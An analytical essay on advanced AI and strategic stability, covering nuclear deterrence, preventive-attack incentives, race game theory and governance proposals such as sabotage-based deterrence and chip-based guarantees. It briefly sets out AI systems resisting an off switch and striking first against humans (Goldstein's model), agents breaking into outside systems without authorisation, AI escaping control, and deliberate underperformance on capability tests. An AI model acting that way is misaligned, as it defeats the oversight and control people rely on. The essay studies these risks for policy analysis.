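Stability makes sense as a goal for AI governance only if AI can create or remove reasons to strike first. The fourth premise of the argument for stability, that the concept carries over from nuclear weapons to advanced AI, depends on how this could happen. AI might help a state find and destroy its rival's nuclear weapons. A state might expect AI to give its rival so large a lead that it would rather fight than let that happen. AI systems might also become parties to a conflict, or cause an accident that a government mistakes for an attack.

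### Finding and destroying hidden weapons

Most second-strike forces survive by hiding, in submarines or on trucks that move around a large country. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz describes how machine learning could make them easier to find. Drones could follow the trucks, and software could combine the drones' reports with other intelligence quickly enough to keep track of each truck. Sensors in narrow waters, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could detect submarines on their way to the open ocean. A government that lost confidence in its ability to hide its forces might feel pressure in a crisis to use them before they were destroyed.

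But a missile can be hard to destroy even after it has been found. Horowitz notes that a truck carrying one can move in the time it takes to pass on its position and launch a strike. Underwater drones would find it hard to track a submarine continuously because they are small, have limited power and struggle to communicate through seawater. He also says that militaries have only begun to bring AI into nuclear operations, so nobody yet has the evidence to measure its effect on stability.

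James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, makes a broader case against the disarming strike in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right at once, and that nobody could test the whole operation in advance. Suppose a state has 100 hidden weapons, and its attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all is 37%. At 99.9% per weapon, it rises to 90%. But the attacker would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that its success rate was at least 99.9%, and it cannot rehearse a surprise attack on another country's submarines.

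The defender can also respond. Fearon mentions decoys, random movements, bombs smuggled into the attacker's country, and missile submarines in Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy ships could not follow. AI could help defenders hide weapons as well as help attackers find them. An article from West Point's Modern War Institute describes hypothetical underwater drones that imitate the behaviour of a missile submarine, and fake images inserted into a rival's satellite feeds.

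A cyberattack could prevent a government from retaliating by blocking orders to its missiles, which might seem simpler than hunting submarines. Fearon argues that the damage would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. States can also disconnect their nuclear systems from outside networks more thoroughly than they do now. However, a government may suspect an intrusion it cannot find. The Modern War Institute article warns that even slight doubt that weapons will be available when leaders order their use could be destabilising.

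AI could also leave leaders less time to think. Horowitz writes that if conventional war becomes much faster, governments may fear losing before they can make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. They might then plan to launch as soon as they detect an attack, or let local commanders decide. Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to add AI tools to their nuclear command systems. It warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgement. It also argues that keeping a "human in the loop" is not enough while governments have not agreed on what that means.

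In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was malfunctioning. An officer who trusted the system more might have reported an attack. An AI warning system would also have to learn mostly from simulations, because there have been hardly any real nuclear attacks. However, Horowitz argues that militaries have good reasons not to automate warning completely, because they want weapons that work and that they control. Software that recognised a launch sooner could also give leaders more time.

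The case against a reliable disarming strike being possible seems strong, but crisis stability can weaken even without one. A more effective first strike lowers Ellsberg's threshold for both sides, even if the attacker still expects some retaliation. Fearon considers mutual fear in an intense crisis a more likely danger than a planned attack, and he proposes making second-strike forces harder to destroy. AI is another technology that can expose or protect nuclear forces.

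### The motive for a preventive attack

Suppose a state expects its rival to build superintelligence within a few years and gain a decisive advantage. Even if the state knows the rival has no plan to attack today, it may have a reason to strike first, because it expects to be at the rival's mercy later. Crisis stability does not measure this preventive motive. Two states with well-hidden missiles might not fear a surprise attack now, yet one could still fear what the other will be able to do in five years.

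Fearon explained in a 1995 article why states in this position may fail to make a deal. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, describes the difficulty as a commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer a particular bargain to war, but one cannot trust the other to keep it.

Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100. If they fight now, each has an even chance of winning all of it and loses 20 in the war either way. Fighting is therefore worth 50 − 20 = 30 to each, so both would do better with an even split. But suppose one state is about to make a breakthrough in AI. If the other expects a settlement worth only 10 afterwards, it does better to attack now. If it expects one worth 40, it does better to wait.

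The rival would promise the state 40 in return for peace, because keeping 60 is better than the 30 it could expect from war. But once the rival has its breakthrough, it has no reason to keep the promise, and the state knows this. So they fight a war that leaves them 40 worse off in total, even though neither has misjudged the other's strength or intentions.

Hiding the state's own missiles removes this motive only if it raises the value of the later settlement. If the state's submarines could still destroy the rival's cities after the breakthrough, the rival could not dictate terms, and the settlement might be worth 40 instead of 10. If the breakthrough let the rival find the submarines, they would not help.

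The rival's submarines make an all-out war more destructive for the state now. If the damage to the state came to 45, fighting would be worth only 5, and the state would wait even for a settlement worth 10. But the state could choose a more limited preventive attack, such as sabotaging a data centre or corrupting the training of an AI model, and hope that its rival would not risk a nuclear war in response.

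States have acted on the preventive motive before. Goldstein cites Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor. Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in Kreps and colleagues, considers preventive attack the path to conflict most relevant to the AGI race. Possible targets include chip factories, power supplies and the researchers themselves. But he adds that China may be content to let American companies make the breakthrough and then copy it, in which case an attack would be counterproductive. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a deterrence regime based on the threat of sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

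The speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size. Goldstein reports Fearon's later argument that rational states may be able to bargain their way through a gradual shift. A state that is slowly losing power can accept a series of small concessions, each making up for the next loss, but a sudden jump leaves no time for this. AI that improves AI is the most obvious possible cause of a jump, and Arms Control Today reports that in July 2026 leading technologists warned that they "could be close to automating AI research".

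### The Manhattan Trap

Some Americans want their country to race for superintelligence as it once raced for the atomic bomb. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the preventive motive undermines the case for racing. That case assumes that superintelligence would give its first builder a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, understand what is at stake and care most about survival. Katzke and Futerman accept these assumptions for the sake of argument, but conclude that China and Russia would then see an American project as a threat to their existence and might attack before it succeeded. The paper calls such an attack "preemptive", but "preventive" is more exact because the purpose would be to stop a future threat.

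Katzke and Futerman think the attacker might use cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even tactical nuclear weapons rather than start a full-scale nuclear war, which would be as bad for it as losing the race. It might count on the United States to prefer a limited war too.

They consider and reject three ways the United States might race without running this risk. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then they would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to hurry. It might keep its project secret, but rivals could notice the electricity, the chips and the movements of researchers. Or the rivals might think they had a good enough chance of winning the race to make war unnecessary, but the race would then be too close for anyone to slow down for safety. Espionage adds to the difficulty, because if rivals can steal the project's results, the American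 lead shrinks, and if they cannot, they have more reason to attack.

This argument works only against people who accept its assumptions. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that a decisive advantage would require both a very rapid leap in military capability and AI that undermines nuclear deterrence. Fearon thinks AI is unlikely to undermine deterrence, and concludes that neither a reckless race nor an attack to prevent a rival's breakthrough is justified. But leaders might attack even if it would be a mistake, because, as Mueller emphasises, they act on what they believe about AI. If advocates of racing persuade both governments that the winner will dominate the loser, there is a real danger of a preventive attack, even if winning would not bring that dominance.

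### When restraint is rational

An agreement not to build superintelligence would remove the motive to strike first to prevent a rival's breakthrough. Whether rational states could keep such an agreement depends on what they think they would gain by breaking it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced than if both did. In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, each side prefers not to race if the other doesn't, and races only because it fears that the other will.

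Katzke and Futerman argue that the race for superintelligence is a trust dilemma, because the winner might lose control of its AI or lose its democracy to whoever controlled the AI. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will also hold back. If racing alone were worth 9, that chance would have to be more than one in two.

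Fear of a rival can still outweigh fear of the technology. In another example, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it, but that there is a 20% chance China will build one if the United States holds back. The United States considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control of its own, so it builds one. If inspections could convince it that the chance of China building one was below 10%, it would hold back.

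The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* calculates how dangerous AI would have to be for restraint to make sense. If losing control would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, racing against a restrained rival makes sense only when the risk of losing control is below 10%. If it would be only as bad as winning would be good, the threshold rises to 50%. Two governments with different estimates could therefore have different incentives in the same race, with one tempted to break any agreement and the other willing to keep it.

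*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper, first models the United States and China in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but in equilibrium each side sabotages the other. Root then adds AI-enabled "wonder weapons", repeated play and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes, each of which makes the competition worse. The effect of repeated play is surprising, because repetition often helps players cooperate by letting them punish betrayal later. Cooperation becomes possible when Root includes dangers that grow over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous capabilities.

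The models are more alike than they seem, because in all of them restraint is hard when states fear only each other and easier when they fear the technology itself. But we can't use any of them to estimate how likely a first strike is, because the payoffs are assumptions about what governments want and believe.

### AI systems as parties to a conflict

Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, applies Fearon's reasoning to war between humans and AI systems. He considers systems that have goals in conflict with human goals, can reason strategically, and are roughly as powerful as humans. They would not need a government of their own, because they could fight as one side in a civil war.

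In Goldstein's model, two sides dispute a pot of resources, and a war would destroy part of it. If each side has an even chance of winning and war would destroy 20% of the pot, each can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the pot from fighting. Any division that gives both sides more than 0.4 is better for both than war. The calculation does not depend on what either side wants the resources for. Goldstein hopes to build institutions that would give AI systems a reason to cooperate "regardless of their particular goals". This is very close to the idea that stability is a matter of incentives.

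Goldstein thinks war between humans and AI systems would be fairly likely. Suppose each side believes it has a 70% chance of winning. If each then expects war to yield 56% of the pot, no division can satisfy both, because each wants more than half. Goldstein expects disagreements like this because tests of AI systems reveal little about how they would perform in a war, and there are no earlier wars to learn from. People may also assume that AI systems will always be obedient, and so overrate their own chances.

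The commitment problem also arises between humans and AI systems. If AI systems keep improving, humans may want to fight while they can still win, and AI systems that foresee this may strike first. Compromise is difficult because the two sides would be bargaining over power itself. Accepting an off switch would weaken the AI systems in every later dispute, while letting them improve themselves without limit would weaken humans.

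A war might also be hard to contain. Schelling argued that enemies limit wars by recognising the same obvious stopping places, such as a coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. AI systems may have no territory, cities or civilians, so the two sides would lack familiar limits that each could respect as long as the other did. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 from a limited war and 0.1 from a total war. A side that fights without limits against a restrained opponent gets 0.3, and the opponent gets nothing. Each side should therefore hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

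Goldstein's remedies include measuring AI capabilities better, capping their growth, giving AI systems territory and letting them take part in democratic politics. But his model covers only the period when the two sides are roughly matched. He says it does not apply to humans stepping on anthills, because a vastly stronger party loses almost nothing by fighting. If AI passed quickly through the range of human ability, bargaining might protect people only briefly.

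The peace Goldstein describes also depends, more than the calculation suggests, on AI systems having goals that a share of the resources can serve. An AI that valued only complete control would gain nothing from half the resources, so it would prefer even a small chance of winning everything to a peaceful division.

### Accidents that look like attacks

In 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) accessed outside computer systems without authorisation, including an Australian government portal. A government could mistake such an incident for the work of another state because a stray agent and a foreign intelligence service may leave the same evidence of a skilled break-in from servers abroad.

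Suppose a government thinks there is a 5% chance that its rival is preparing an attack. If the rival is preparing one, there is a 50% chance that the government will find an intruder in its power grid. If not, there is a 1% chance that a stray AI agent will cause the same kind of intrusion. Finding an intruder then raises the government's estimate from 5% to 72%. If the chance of a stray agent is 10% instead, the estimate rises only to 21%. More frequent accidents would make each intrusion weaker evidence of an attack, but there would be more intrusions, and a real attacker could hide among them.

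*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants played senior members of the US National Security Council, who had to work out what the attack meant for national security and recommend a response.

Doubt about the culprit also makes deliberate attacks harder to deter. A large missile strike would be obvious, but Mueller notes that an attacker might be able to deny sabotage or a cyberattack, and a state cannot credibly threaten to retaliate against someone it cannot identify. Sabotage might also cause an accident. The Modern War Institute article warns that feeding false data to a rival's AI could damage the safeguards that keep it under control.

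### Differences from nuclear weapons

In 1949, British and American aircraft collected radioactive dust from the first Soviet atomic test, which showed Washington that its nuclear monopoly was over. According to the Modern War Institute article, superintelligence will probably produce no comparable evidence. There may be no single moment when it arrives, and even its developers may take time to recognise it. A state that can't tell how close its rival is has a reason to wait, since the breakthrough may never come, but also a reason to attack early, since it might not notice the breakthrough in time.

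Sarah Kreps thinks a long period of such ambiguity is the main danger, and that a faster, more transparent race might be more stable (Kreps and colleagues). In the same volume, Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, sees speed as the danger because competitors cut corners on safety. Kreps's solution also depends on openness, but a state that fears sabotage has a strong reason to hide its progress.

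The effects of AI may also spread slowly. Electricity took decades to transform economies, and countries that did not invent it could still benefit from it. If AI follows the same pattern, the leader's rivals will have time to adapt, and they will have much less reason to launch a preventive attack than if a single breakthrough decided the competition.

A more basic difference is that a state can build a nuclear weapon and never use it. Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety arguments quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, argues that on the safety movement's own view, building superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act. The loser of the race could not build its own in retaliation. If he is right, a second strike would have to come from something else, most obviously the nuclear weapons that states already have. The fourth premise is therefore only partly true. We can ask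 whether anyone has a reason to strike first in the AI race, as we can with the nuclear balance, but we can't assume that states can remove that reason by the same means.

Private companies build most advanced AI and publish some of it for anyone to download, whereas governments built the first nuclear weapons in secret. A government may be unable to promise restraint on behalf of these companies, and a rival may be unable to tell a company's ambitions from a state's. But private control could also make a lead in AI less frightening. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might doubt that Washington could control and use AGI built by a private American laboratory.

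AI is also valuable in peacetime, which makes agreements harder to verify. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in Kreps and colleagues, argue that military and civilian AI are so alike and so closely connected that inspectors would have to examine a country's military and economic secrets. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be separate from the rest of the economy and easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That might be true of a secret government programme, but it is less plausible if superintelligence is developed from the models that companies already sell to the public.

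The same civilian value could weaken the motive to strike. In the example of the two states, suppose the breakthrough makes the total worth 400 instead of 100. The weaker state then waits, because even a settlement that gives it only a tenth is worth 40. This assumes that the state cares more about what it receives than about its rival's power over it. Katzke and Futerman, however, assume that survival comes first, and a government that feared for its survival might attack even if peace would make it rich.

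## Proposals for keeping AI competition stable

A state that fears a rival's breakthrough in AI has a motive to attack preventively, and strategists disagree about how to respond. Some want to use the threat of attack to deter anyone from seeking dominance. Others want to make attacks less useful, stop anyone from gaining a large lead, or convince the leader's rivals that they would survive its victory. They all call the result "stable", but a situation that is stable by one proposal's definition can be unstable by another's.

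### Deterrence by sabotage

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) bases deterrence on the preventive motive. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state racing to build superintelligence could either lose control of its AI and endanger everyone, or keep control and gain the power to dominate its rivals. Both possibilities give rivals a reason to disable the project, and a state that expects this has less reason to start.

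They describe an escalation ladder with five steps:

1. **Espionage.** Spies get into the messages, devices and buildings of AI developers to learn what to target.
2. **Covert sabotage.** Insiders or hackers corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often, so that the finished model disappoints. The precedent is Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges.
3. **Overt cyberattacks.** Attackers delete code or disable a data centre's cooling or power, and no longer expect to stay hidden.
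4. **Physical attacks** on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
5. **Broader hostilities.** The state attacks many data centres at once or threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues claim that MAIM already describes the situation between the AI superpowers, because attacking an AI project is much easier than protecting one. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders or hackers could still get in. But states may not yet be deterred, even though the means of sabotage already exist, because a threat deters only those who expect it. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that states must first recognise the situation they are in.

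On this account, a project is at risk if even one rival finds it unacceptable. If three rivals each have an independent 20% chance of deciding to sabotage it, the chance that at least one will is 49%. The most fearful or worst-informed government therefore has a lot of influence over what the others can build.

Hendrycks and colleagues also want governments to strengthen MAIM. Rivals would make clear what each step of the escalation ladder means, so that neither mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They would build large data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them, much as the ABM Treaty limited missile defences. Inspectors would distinguish attempts at superintelligence from ordinary commercial services. These inspectors might be AI systems that report only whether a site complies, so that no human sees its secrets. The standoff is meant to give states the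 time and motive to develop better verification, not to last for decades.

MAIM maintains a situation in which no one has a monopoly on superintelligence. This stability serves the few states able to sabotage a superpower's projects, a threat most countries cannot make. If the standoff succeeded, people who would have benefited from more capable AI, such as patients waiting for a new drug, would also lose something.

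### Delaney's three claims

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three claims. Delaney is a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. For simplicity, he supposes that the United States leads in AI and China is the saboteur:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
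2. If China expects this, it will sabotage American AI development.
3. If it does, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

He gives the first claim about a 70% probability, and each of the other two about 60% if the claims before it are true. Multiplying these gives MAIM about a 25% chance of operating as described. Even if one of the three claims were certain, the chance would be at most 42%.

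Delaney doubts the first claim, arguing that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that present methods will lead to superintelligence, and that even an early superintelligence would struggle to neutralise a nuclear arsenal. China might also refrain from sabotage because it fears retaliation or expects to catch up quickly. The United States might carry on in hardened or dispersed data centres, or assume that China is bluffing, since many Chinese "final warnings" have come to nothing. China could, however, make it easier for the United States to back down by offering to slow its own programme too.

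These are one person's estimates, and his definition of the second claim may make the total too low. He counts it as true only if attacks delay American AI by at least six months. If the threat of attack kept the United States from racing at all, the claim would count as false, even though deterrence would have fully succeeded.

Delaney separates this prediction from the question of whether MAIM is desirable, which depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much having extra time would help researchers make superintelligence safe, and whether a future shared with China is better than one the United States dominates. People who disagree about these things should want opposite policies. Someone who prefers MAIM might advise American developers not to seek the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what they are doing, while someone who prefers an American lead would harden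 the data centres and threaten severe retaliation.

The original proposal has conflicting aims for cybersecurity. Hendrycks and colleagues want developers to guard their models against terrorists, but MAIM works better if foreign intelligence services can get into the same companies. Developers may be able to build security that stops a criminal gang but not a major government, but a model stolen by one government could then leak to others.

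### Observability and red lines

Sabotage makes sense only if a government knows roughly how far along its rival is. In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubt that a government would know this. Mazarr restates their case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, arguing that intelligence about a rival's AI would be too unreliable to justify starting a war and that each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia".

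Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that these dangers come from the race for superintelligence itself. A government with no MAIM doctrine could also panic over a bad intelligence report. They expect inspections to make such reports more accurate, and they expect the threat of sabotage to give states a reason to let inspectors in. This is a plausible route to cooperation, but it means MAIM would be most dangerous at the beginning, when governments were ready to attack and inspections had not yet begun.

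Critics also object that MAIM has no clear red line, meaning a threshold that everyone knows will provoke an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing it at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop the next generation of AI fully autonomously. One critic, David Abecassis, argues that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time at months to years, and that states could agree on earlier red lines if necessary. If a state needs two months to detect a recursion and one month to prepare an attack, a recursion that takes a year would leave it nine months to negotiate first. A recursion that takes six weeks would finish before the state detected it, so any attack would have to come before the recursion began.

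Delaney points out that a developer could also approach the line gradually. Suppose AI systems do 60% of a laboratory's research one year, 80% the next and 95% the year after, while people still approve each new model. The laboratory would not have crossed the line as Hendrycks and Khoja define it, but a rival might have good reason to be afraid.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that vague threats can deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no country seems willing to test how destructive it would have to be. But a government can easily stay far from that threshold by leaving other countries' power grids alone, whereas staying far from an undefined threshold in AI would require it to hold back research that its companies do every day.

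As a last resort, they say, early sabotage can itself serve as a warning to a rival that it has crossed a line. This fits badly with the original paper's advice to use attacks that look like ordinary faults. Such attacks are easy to disguise because training runs often go wrong anyway, but a developer who blames a bug won't know it has been warned.

### Whether sabotage would deter or escalate

According to Rehman and colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, a state that gives up its AI programme for fear of sabotage loses much the same thing as a state that continues and has its programme destroyed. If so, a state has little to lose by continuing.

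The threat of sabotage may not deter a state that would lose only the project itself. Suppose, as an invented example, that a successful project is worth 100 to the state, stopping is worth 0, and rivals have an 80% chance of disabling the project. The state then expects to gain 20 from racing, minus 80% of any further loss that sabotage would cause, so it should stop only if that further loss is more than 25. Losing the money already spent on the project might be enough, as might the destruction of data centres that also serve ordinary customers. Quiet interference with a training run might not be, so the mildest steps on the ladder are also the least likely to deter.

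Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM would still be useful against a state determined to race. That state would have to divert money from research to protection. It might avoid the most dangerous methods, and by ignoring the warnings it would reveal its intentions. These are real advantages, but they are advantages of a sabotage campaign after deterrence has failed. They compare MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran, unlike China and the United States, had no nuclear weapons with which to respond.

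The RAND critics expect such a campaign to escalate. In Mazarr's restatement, neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and a doctrine of threatening such strikes would create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". The 2025 commentary also called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja disagree, arguing that the state bidding for total dominance is the aggressor and its rivals are defending themselves. They expect international norms to change once governments understand the stakes. Until then, a government that sees its AI companies as legitimate businesses will probably respond to an attack on them as aggression.

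Mazarr also argues that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War. Mutual assured destruction relied on neither side being able to disarm the other, whereas MAIM requires each side to remain able to strike first. Whether this criticism is fair depends on whether a data centre is more like a city, which Schelling wanted exposed, or a missile, which he wanted safe, although it can resemble both at once.

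As long as states sabotage each other with human spies and ordinary missiles, a state whose data centres are destroyed can still hit back in kind. It might not be able to if the AI in those data centres does most of its hacking, so MAIM could lose its crisis stability as AI improves. Hendrycks and Khoja say that comparisons with the assumptions of nuclear deterrence are unhelpful because MAIM does not rely on retaliation. That may excuse the imperfect analogy, but governments would still have to consider who gains by striking first.

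### Resilience in place of threats

Mazarr bases his alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, on the forecast that superintelligence will emerge in many small steps and at different times in different fields. Even a brilliant scientific discovery needs testing and manufacturing before it changes the balance of power. There would then be no single moment when a state had to attack or submit. The greater danger would be a growing series of separate harms, such as a terrorist designing a pathogen or an AI system escaping control. Threatening another great power's data centres does little to prevent such harms. The 2026 break-ins by AI agents into outside computer systems are an early example of the kind he describes.

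The strategy has four parts. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would gather better intelligence on AI abroad, and it would keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. Above all, it would make its AI infrastructure and the rest of society better able to withstand attacks and accidents, for example by dispersing data centres and preparing essential services to keep working during a disruption.

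Mazarr wants this resilience to serve the same purpose as secure retaliation did in the Cold War, but hiding AI infrastructure could have a different effect from hiding missiles, because a rival knows what a hidden submarine carries but may not know whether a hidden data centre is training the system it fears. The better both countries hide and disperse their AI, the less each can know about the other's progress, and the second part of the strategy depends on that knowledge.

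The promise not to attack also removes a way of stopping a dangerous project. Under Mazarr's plan, people who fear that any superintelligence would escape control would have to rely on domestic safety measures and whatever cooperation the two governments could arrange. If each government's rule is never to fall behind, the competition could continue indefinitely.

Mazarr's forecast is also uncertain. He argues that neither side expects a sudden defeat, because Americans are confident of staying ahead and Chinese experts see the competition as gradual. But the July 2026 warning about automating AI research makes a sudden jump more plausible, and Mazarr accepts that leaders might act on a mistaken fear of one.

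Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy is meant to depend less on any forecast. In nuclear planning, riding out an attack means absorbing it before responding, so that nobody has to launch on a warning that may be false. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make AI infrastructure more resilient and to develop counters to a rival's AI-enabled weapons as quickly as those weapons change. This would deter aggression without interrupting American technological progress. Stability here means that a country can survive surprises with its options open. Mueller also co-wrote the RAND critique of MAIM. Rideout differs from MAIM mainly in trying to reduce vulnerability rather than preserve it.

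The Rideout strategy is written for one country, so a rival's safety matters only indirectly. The ability to defeat a rival's new weapons could also frighten that rival, because it would help a state planning to strike first, much like the partial missile defences in Kent's calculations. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), another RAND paper, presents resilience as part of a competitive national AI strategy. By McNamara's reasoning, though, a government should want its rival to be resilient too.

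### Verified balances of power

In *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose adding a secure processor to each AI chip to help prevent a dangerous lead from arising. The processor could prove to outsiders what the chip had been doing or stop the chip from breaking agreed rules. States might use such chips to support a balance-of-power guarantee, an assurance that AI development will not greatly change the relative strength of the major powers.

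Aarne and Petrie describe seven forms of this guarantee. The table lists what someone would have to measure or check for each form, along with its weaknesses. Aarne and Petrie mention some of these weaknesses, and others follow from their descriptions.

| Form of guarantee | What to measure or check | What could still change the balance |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on training inputs | Model size, data and computing operations | Better algorithms |
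| Cap on total computing power | Number of AI chips in use | More efficient use of the chips |
| Cap on AI capabilities | Results of tests that developers cannot cheat | Running more copies of an equally capable model |
| Sharing of leading models | Whether other states have usable access | Unequal computing power |
| Mutual veto over AI development | Whether all important chips obey the veto | Secret chips |
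| Single international project | Whether advanced research continues elsewhere | A secret national project |
| Cap on military forces | Numbers of drones and other weapons | Cyberattacks, persuasion or better strategy |

The quantities that are easiest to measure are only loosely related to power. Suppose two states accept the same cap on training inputs, but better algorithms increase what one can achieve with those inputs by 100% a year and what the other can achieve by 50%. After three years, the first state gets about 2.4 times as much out of the same inputs as the second. A cap on capabilities would address this directly, but a developer would have a strong incentive to make its AI do badly on the tests used to enforce the cap.

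Inspectors would also need to check the chips themselves. Aarne and Petrie suggest examining one finished device in a thousand. If someone slips 1,000 compromised chips into production, inspectors have a 63% chance of examining at least one of them. The chance rises to 99% for 5,000 chips, so sampling would be good at exposing preparations for a large secret training run. But a thief might need only one compromised chip to copy a powerful model, and random sampling would almost certainly miss it. The models would therefore need other defences, including seals that disable a chip if someone tampers with it.

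The mutual veto is the closest to MAIM. Each group of states could disable much of the others' computing power, giving a state that was falling behind some leverage to demand a slowdown or a share of the technology. Aarne and Petrie call this a less explosive version of MAIM. It might also be more stable in a crisis. If chips stopped working unless every group regularly renewed their licences, a state whose chips had been switched off could still retaliate by refusing to renew its rival's, whereas a first strike can destroy a state's missiles before it uses them.

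Most of these guarantees would require the leading state to give up or share an advantage. That state would probably prefer what Aarne and Petrie call a sovereignty guarantee, under which it could keep its lead but would promise not to undermine other countries' nuclear deterrents or deploy offensive weapons that threaten them. A weaker state has reason to distrust this offer. By the time unforeseen weapons appeared, it might be too far behind to insist on new terms, so it would do better to demand a balance of power while it still had influence. Countries other than the major powers might gain little from either arrangement, since a guarantee that preserves the present balance also preserves their weakness.

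### A promise not to use the lead

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, accept that the United States might gain a decisive advantage and ask how it could convince its rivals that it would not use that advantage to threaten their survival. They call such a use "trampling". This reassurance is meant to protect the United States from a preventive attack. Hendrycks and Khoja say that states cannot trust a rival with superintelligence, but Patell and Guest object that this ignores the possibility of deliberately building trust.

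The promise faces the same commitment problem as any deal made before a shift in power. American leaders might also change in the meantime, or having so much power might change them. These problems make ordinary signals of goodwill unreliable. Suppose that avoiding a preventive attack is worth 50 to any American government, and that dominating its rivals later would be worth another 100 to an aggressive government but nothing to a restrained one. Both kinds would give up 40 now to look peaceful, so rivals could not use that sacrifice to tell them apart.

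A deposit worth 120 would work better. The United States would forfeit it by breaking its promise, and even the aggressive government would prefer to keep the deposit. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. But if AI raised the value of dominance from 100 to 1,000, the deposit would be too small. An aggressive government might also try to seize the chips by force, though it would have to overcome its victim and the host country at the same time.

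Under a stronger commitment, the United States would make trampling impossible, for example by building AI that refuses to help with it. Nobody can yet make AI refuse reliably, and rivals would need proof that the United States had no secret system without this restriction. Research by an AI that followed the restriction could still lead to new weapons. Engineers might try to make each generation of AI pass the restriction on to the next, but a method that achieved this could also lock in a mistake.

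Patell and Guest also propose steps that need no new technology, such as giving Congress more control over first strikes. The wording of such a law would matter. The War Powers Consultation Act of 2014, which never passed, defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces and lasting more than a week. That definition might not cover an attack by AI-controlled weapons, which could end within hours and involve no soldiers.

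Modest steps could still make a difference if rivals are unsure what will happen. Suppose China thinks there is a 30% chance that AI can provide a decisive advantage, a 50% chance that the United States would be the one to gain it, and a 40% chance that the United States would then trample China. The overall risk is 6%. If American restraint reduces the last figure to 20%, the risk falls to 3%, which might be low enough to prevent an attack. If China were certain that the United States would gain the advantage, the same restraint would reduce the risk from 40% to 20%, which might still be intolerable.

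Under this kind of stability, the promise covers only threats to a weaker state's survival, so the leader could still use its advantage to dictate terms on trade or disputed territory. A government that values equality with the United States, as China's does, would have to give up much of what it wants in return for safety.

### Defensive stability

In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, Eric Drexler argues for cooperation on the grounds that no government can be sure what its rivals have built or stolen, or how new weapons would perform in a war. In 2023, for example, the discovery of the Volt Typhoon hacking operation showed that Chinese teams had been inside critical American infrastructure for years without detection. Drexler concludes that nobody can be confident of winning an AI arms race, so seeking dominance is a gamble.

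He thinks it would be dangerous if this uncertainty disappeared. A state that became sure it was losing might take extreme measures, such as exploding a nuclear weapon high above the ocean to destroy unprotected electronics for hundreds of kilometres inland. It might hope that its rival would not respond by killing people. But uncertainty gives only partial protection, because a state that merely suspects it is losing may still attack early.

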